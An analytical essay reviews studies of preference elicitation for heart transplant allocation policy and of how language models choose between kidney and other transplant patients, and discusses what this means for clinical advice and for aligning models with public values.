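When officials wrote the current American rules for allocating donor lungs, they invited people to compare attributes such as blood type and distance and say which should count for more. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that questions like this confuse means with ends. Someone may want urgency to count heavily because she wants fewer people to die waiting, but she can't tell how many deaths a particular weight on urgency would prevent. So the researchers described the results of two whole systems for allocating hearts and asked people which they preferred.

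In one question, Option B gained 10.4 years of life per donor heart, compared with 9.7 for Option A. B also had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from deprived areas. Respondents could choose A, choose B or answer "too close to call".

Every question described the same six outcomes, which the researchers chose with clinical experts. The table gives each outcome's range and the average weight that respondents' choices implied for it.

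| Outcome | Range | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 |
| One-year survival on the list without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from deprived areas | 20% to 80% | 0.09 |
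| Miles each heart travels (fewer is better) | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are hard to match, because they have blood type O or antibodies that rule out many donors.

The program assumes that each respondent values a system by a weighted sum of the six outcomes, each rescaled to a range of length 1. Every answer rules out some weights. Suppose that only the first two outcomes differ, and that a respondent gives a weight of w to years of life and 1 − w to survival on the list. System A is better by 0.2 on years of life, and system B is better by 0.3 on survival. If she chooses A, then 0.2w must be at least 0.3(1 − w), so w is at least 0.6. The next question can test whether w is above or below 0.8, and later questions can narrow the range further.

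With six outcomes, the program does the same for all the weights together. After at most 30 of these questions, it asks further questions to sort a sample of the remaining possibilities, and stops when its estimate is within a set margin of error.

Modelling preferences as a weighted sum keeps the survey short. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the only assumption about people's preferences is that more of a good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. But a weighted sum can't express diminishing returns or a minimum standard. A fall in the transplant rate for patients from deprived areas from 30 to 20 per cent counts as much as a fall from 80 to 70, which many prioritarians would reject.

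Twenty-six people finished the survey, after an average of 40 questions each (range 17 to 74). Another 22 gave up, typically after about eight questions.

The weights are hard to interpret without the ranges. Years of life have a weight of 0.37 over a range of 17 years, so one extra year per heart adds about 0.022 to a system's value. One percentage point of survival on the list adds 0.0056. The average respondent would therefore give up a year of life per heart for a rise of about four percentage points in survival on the list, or of nearly 15 points in the transplant rate for patients from deprived areas.

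To test the weights, the researchers used them to predict each respondent's answers to ten more questions. The predictions were exactly right 75.8 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent excluding pairs that respondents had called too close. Guessing would be much less accurate, and perfect accuracy is probably impossible because people often change their answers when a question about kidney patients is repeated.

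Zilberstein and colleagues also gave language models the earlier answers and written explanations of 13 respondents, to test whether the models could find anything the weighted sum had missed. The weighted sum predicted 82.3 per cent of these respondents' answers, and the best language model predicted 79.2 per cent. The gap is only four answers out of 130, so it is weak evidence that people actually think in weighted sums, but it suggests that using one loses little accuracy in a survey like this.

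### What the learned objective chose

The researchers then trained a program to optimise for the average weights and tested it in a simulation of American heart transplants from April to December 2019. They compared it with the current rules, which sort patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, and with a policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life. The last column shows the best possible result, judged by the average weights, for someone who knows in advance which hearts and patients will arrive.

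| | Current rules | Life years only | Learned objective | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Rate for patients from deprived areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
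| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Value under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible value | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

These results support the case for maximising a single number. The policy that considered only years of life reached 92 per cent of the best possible value, on a scale partly based on ordinary respondents' concerns about fairness, while the current rules reached 66 per cent. It more than doubled the years of life gained from each heart without worsening survival on the waiting list, even though the current rules give priority to urgent patients. Anyone who objects to maximisation in medicine should be able to explain what would justify losing that many years of life.

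The same policy also gave transplants to a smaller share of biologically disadvantaged patients than the current rules did, 56.2 per cent against 58.5. Part of this difference could be chance, but blood type is a likely reason. Patients with type O blood can receive hearts only from type O donors, while type O hearts suit patients of any blood type. A policy that only maximises the gain will sometimes give a type O heart to a patient who had other options. The learned objective raised the rate to 59.5 per cent, and raised the rate for patients from deprived areas by more than five points. In exchange, patients gained 0.11 fewer years of life per heart, or about 40 days, a trade that very few people who value fairness at all would refuse.

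The shares of the best possible value are less meaningful than they look, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we set zero at the current rules instead, the learned objective achieves 84 per cent of the possible improvement and the life-years policy 77 per cent. The order is the same, but both now look further from the best possible value.

The gains also depend on forecasts, because about nine-tenths of the learned objective's advantage over the current rules comes from years of life, which the simulation estimates with statistical survival models. Choosing the highest forecasts tends to select overestimates, so the true advantage is probably smaller than the one in the table. Still, an estimate would have to be very wrong to reverse a difference between 4.5 and 10 years.

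### Whose preferences to combine

The 26 respondents came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. Most lived in the north-eastern United States. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that 26 is comparable to the number of large American heart transplant centres, but this is little help because the respondents didn't represent those centres. The sample's makeup is a bigger problem than its size. The average weight for years of life has a standard error of only about 0.03, so asking more academics would probably change it little, but asking heart patients, nurses or people in poor neighbourhoods might change it a great deal.

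A different group of respondents would have produced a different learned policy, but they would probably have ranked the policies in the table as these 26 did. The learned policy is better than the current rules on everything except distance, so only someone who cared far more about miles than about years of life would prefer the current rules. Almost anyone who gives the transplant rate in deprived areas at least a tenth of the weight they give to years of life would also prefer the learned policy to the life-years policy.

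Respondents could not add outcomes to the list of six, and this restriction is more serious. The list omits age, quality of life and time spent waiting, so respondents could not argue that patients who had waited longer should have priority. Under the current rules, waiting time decides between patients in the same tier, and critics of the LYFT plan for kidneys defended the claims of patients who had waited for years.

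Asking only about results also builds in consequentialism. A respondent who thinks a hospital should keep its promise to the next patient on the list, whatever this does to the averages, can't express that view by choosing between two sets of averages. Designers can add the promise as a constraint, just as the simulation already forbids transplants between incompatible blood types, but they would have to write it by hand because this kind of survey can't reveal that anyone wanted it.

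Even people who care only about results may care about their order. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, asked 33 people to make 20 choices each about who should get a scarce cure in an imaginary epidemic. People's priorities depended on who had already received it. To allow for this, the researchers value the help given to a group as

w × min(x, c)

where w is the group's weight, x is the share of the group that has received the cure and c is the share that counts as enough. Once x reaches c, curing more of the group adds nothing, and other groups come first. The sample was too small for the results to be statistically significant, but the idea is plausible, and the fixed weights in the heart study can't represent it.

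After choosing whom to ask, designers still have to combine the answers. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and showed that maximising the average is the same as maximising the sum of all the respondents' utility functions. Their method therefore still maximises a sum across people, even though it lets respondents reject the plain sum of health as the objective.

A sum that uses respondents' average weights can leave some of them with nothing they wanted. Suppose two respondents care only about years of life and a third cares only about patients who are hard to match. One system scores 10 on years of life and 0 on hard-to-match patients, and another scores 6 on both. The average weights are two-thirds and one-third, so the first system gets 6.7 and the second gets 6. The program chooses the first, which gives the third respondent 0, although the second would have given everyone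 6 out of 10. Leximin applied to the respondents would choose the second.

Something like this may have happened in the heart survey. The weights for biologically disadvantaged patients averaged 0.10 but had a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few respondents cared about these patients a great deal and most cared very little. Averaging gives those few some influence, where a majority vote might have given them none.

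A utilitarian needn't defend this sum, because a respondent's opinion about who should get a heart isn't part of her well-being. Averaging is better understood as a voting rule, which raises the usual questions, such as who gets a vote and whether strong feelings should count for more. Before averaging, the researchers put everyone's weights on a common scale, so that nobody had more influence by caring more about the whole subject. That seems fair for a vote, but it was the researchers' choice and not something the data required.

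### Language models that fix on one trait

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of. Any priorities it has between patients are a by-product of this training, and there is no table of weights where anyone can look them up. Researchers can find out what these priorities are by asking the model the same questions they ask people.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compared people's choices between patients with those of nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced all nine. The researchers put 14 pairs of patients to each model 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models agreed less when the patients differed in how many dependants they had. Claude 3.5 Haiku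 preferred patients with fewer dependants, while most people chose those with more. Across all the pairs, people went against the majority answer 17 per cent of the time, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent for the models.

The models differed more from people when several traits conflicted. Given the eight types of patient from the kidney exchange study, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or habits, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People also generally put age before drinking, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. The DeepSeek models' strict priority for age has the same form as leximin, but it isn't based on who is worst off.

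In cases designed to divide opinion, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work after the transplant, and less weight to the time the patient had waited. In this respect the models were closer to a maximiser than the public was, although none of them were instructed to maximise anything.

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, the models hardly ever chose it, while people chose it fairly often in most of the 14 cases. Rewording the option as "both patients are too similar" made little difference.

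### Models that assign blame and then choose at random

Hosseini and colleagues found almost the opposite. They tested 12 models, most of them newer, and ran seven of these both with and without extended reasoning before the answer, for a total of 19 configurations. They gave the models the kidney vignettes in which one of two patients had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs.

In one set of vignettes, the researchers asked whether this patient was responsible for the behaviour. The models' average rating was 4.43 out of 5, and the human average was 4.42. But when the models had to allocate a kidney, they chose at random in 83 per cent of trials, whereas most people gave it to the patient with healthier habits. The models also agreed much more strongly than people that deciding by the patient's behaviour would be unfair (5.6 against 3.9 out of 7).

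The models also made more allowance for ignorance than people did. When the patient had no easy way to learn about the risk, the models' average rating of the patient's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 to 2.1 out of 7, while people's ratings changed by less than half a point. The models treated a patient whom an AI had misinformed about the risk much like one who had never had the information.

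Extended reasoning led most models to rate the patient as more responsible, but it also made random choices slightly more common. Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning of five models, including 279 answers that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. Of these answers, 97 per cent acknowledged the patient's responsibility and gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside. This is only moderate evidence that the models were applying a principle, because the researchers classified the answers mainly by keywords and a model's written reasons may not have produced its choice.

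A few models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient with healthier habits. GPT-5.4 mini chose the patient with the unhealthy past about a fifth of the time, which people hardly ever did.

Choosing at random doesn't distinguish an egalitarian from a maximiser here, because both patients have the same prospects. The models' rating of unfairness is a better clue, because a maximiser's only concern about using behaviour to break a tie would be its wider effects.

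### Why the two studies disagree about coins

Hosseini and colleagues, who also worked on *Who Gets the Kidney?*, attribute the conflict to differences between the choices in the two studies. In the earlier study, patients differed in facts such as age and health, which many people accept as reasons for choosing. In the later one, they differed only in past behaviour, and a doctor had said that this behaviour wouldn't affect the result of the transplant.

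The wording of the random option doesn't explain the difference. The researchers tried several versions with five of the newer models, which took the third option 79 per cent of the time when it was "decide randomly", 74 per cent when it was "flip a coin" and 59 per cent when it was "decline to choose".

The explanation based on reasons is plausible but incomplete, because some pairs in the earlier study also differed only in drinking, and the models confidently chose the lighter drinker. The doctor's forecast may explain the difference, because a model without one can treat heavy drinking as a sign that the new kidney will do badly, whereas blame is the only reason left to prefer the lighter drinker once the forecast is given. Results for hip replacements support this slightly. Smoking makes it harder to recover from that operation, which is a medical reason to prefer the non-smoker, and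 models chose the non-smoker in 23 per cent of trials, compared with 16 per cent for kidneys. But a few models produced most of that difference, and it wasn't statistically significant.

The models themselves are another possible cause. Only Llama 3.3 was in both studies, and developers may have trained the newer models harder to avoid anything that looks like discrimination. The format of the session also mattered. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question with no earlier questions in view, random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent. Giving the old pairs of patients to the new models, with and without the doctor's forecast, would show how much each of these causes contributes. Until then, it is not safe to generalise that language models are too decisive or that they prefer lotteries.

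### What this means for a model that advises clinicians

The danger in the earlier study is false certainty. Suppose doctors at a hundred hospitals would split 70 to 30 over a pair of patients. If they all follow the same model, the split may become 100 to 0, and no doctor will see that the case was controversial. *Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends showing several reasonable options with how often each comes up, and letting the model defer to a person, with a record kept when it does. But the frequencies would have to come from surveys of people, because one model gives nearly the same answer every time and so reveals little about how much people disagree.

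A model whose choices are dominated by one patient trait also gives poor advice on trade-offs. A clinician who asks about a 69-year-old and a 70-year-old in much better health wants to know whether the difference in health should outweigh the difference in age. If the model always favours the younger patient, it will confidently choose the 69-year-old without weighing health, and the clinician may not notice unless she tries several versions of the case.

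Hosseini and colleagues worry about a different misunderstanding. A clinician may see that a model agrees with her about a patient's responsibility and assume that its recommendation takes this into account, when the model has ignored it. The recommendation may still be right. The NHS also generally disregards blame, so on this point the models are closer to official practice than the public is. The clinician needs to know which rule the model is following so that she can disagree with it openly.

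A rule that changes with the software is harder to defend. In the test of written reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose at random every time and GPT-5.4 mini did so 41 per cent of the time. A hospital that switched to GPT-5.4 mini to save money would also change how it treats smokers, without anyone deciding to. Hospitals would notice the change only if they ran the same test cases before and after every update, which is one of the checks that *Who Gets the Kidney?* proposes. If the agreed rule is a lottery, the hospital should run it with a random number generator, because language models are bad at choosing at random.

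### Whether to copy human judgement

Developers can make a model choose more like people by training it on people's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* trained four small models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78 per cent with the same data.

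After the training, the models flipped coins roughly as often as people did, but they had not learned what makes people hesitate. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Part of the gain in accuracy came from favouring light drinkers more strongly, as the people in the data did. By the usual measure, this made the models better aligned with human values. It also made them better advisers if people were thinking of how long the kidney would last, but if people were blaming patients for drinking, the models learned to penalise patients for it. The training data doesn't separate these motives.

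Copying people's choices also requires those choices to be stable. In the study of repeated kidney choices, Keswani and colleagues found that programs made 5 to 16 per cent more errors in predicting the participants whose answers and priorities shifted most. They ask whether an AI should follow such a person's earlier view or her later one. The later view seems better if she has thought about it more, but worse if she was just getting tired.

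A defender of copying can argue that the alternative is worse, because a model that doesn't follow the public's values will follow those of its developers, whom nobody elected and whose confidence that the public is prejudiced may itself be a prejudice. This objection is serious when a company quietly corrects people's moral views, but much weaker when a hospital or legislature publicly rules out certain reasons, as anti-discrimination law already does.

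Even utilitarians who add up preferences leave some out. Harsanyi excluded those that come from malice or envy, because he thought a theory based on goodwill towards everyone has no reason to satisfy them. A health service could similarly decide first, with public argument and a right of appeal, which facts about a patient may count, and then use people's survey answers to decide how much each permitted fact should count. Surveys seem much better suited to weighing reasons than to deciding what counts as a reason, since a respondent who picks a patient in half a minute doesn't have to justify the choice to the patient who wasn't chosen.

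The heart study came close to this arrangement, because nobody could use its list of outcomes to vote against drinkers. But a list can't exclude every prejudice. For example, counting the hours a patient could work after a transplant would put many disabled people last, even though it may look like a neutral measure of benefit.
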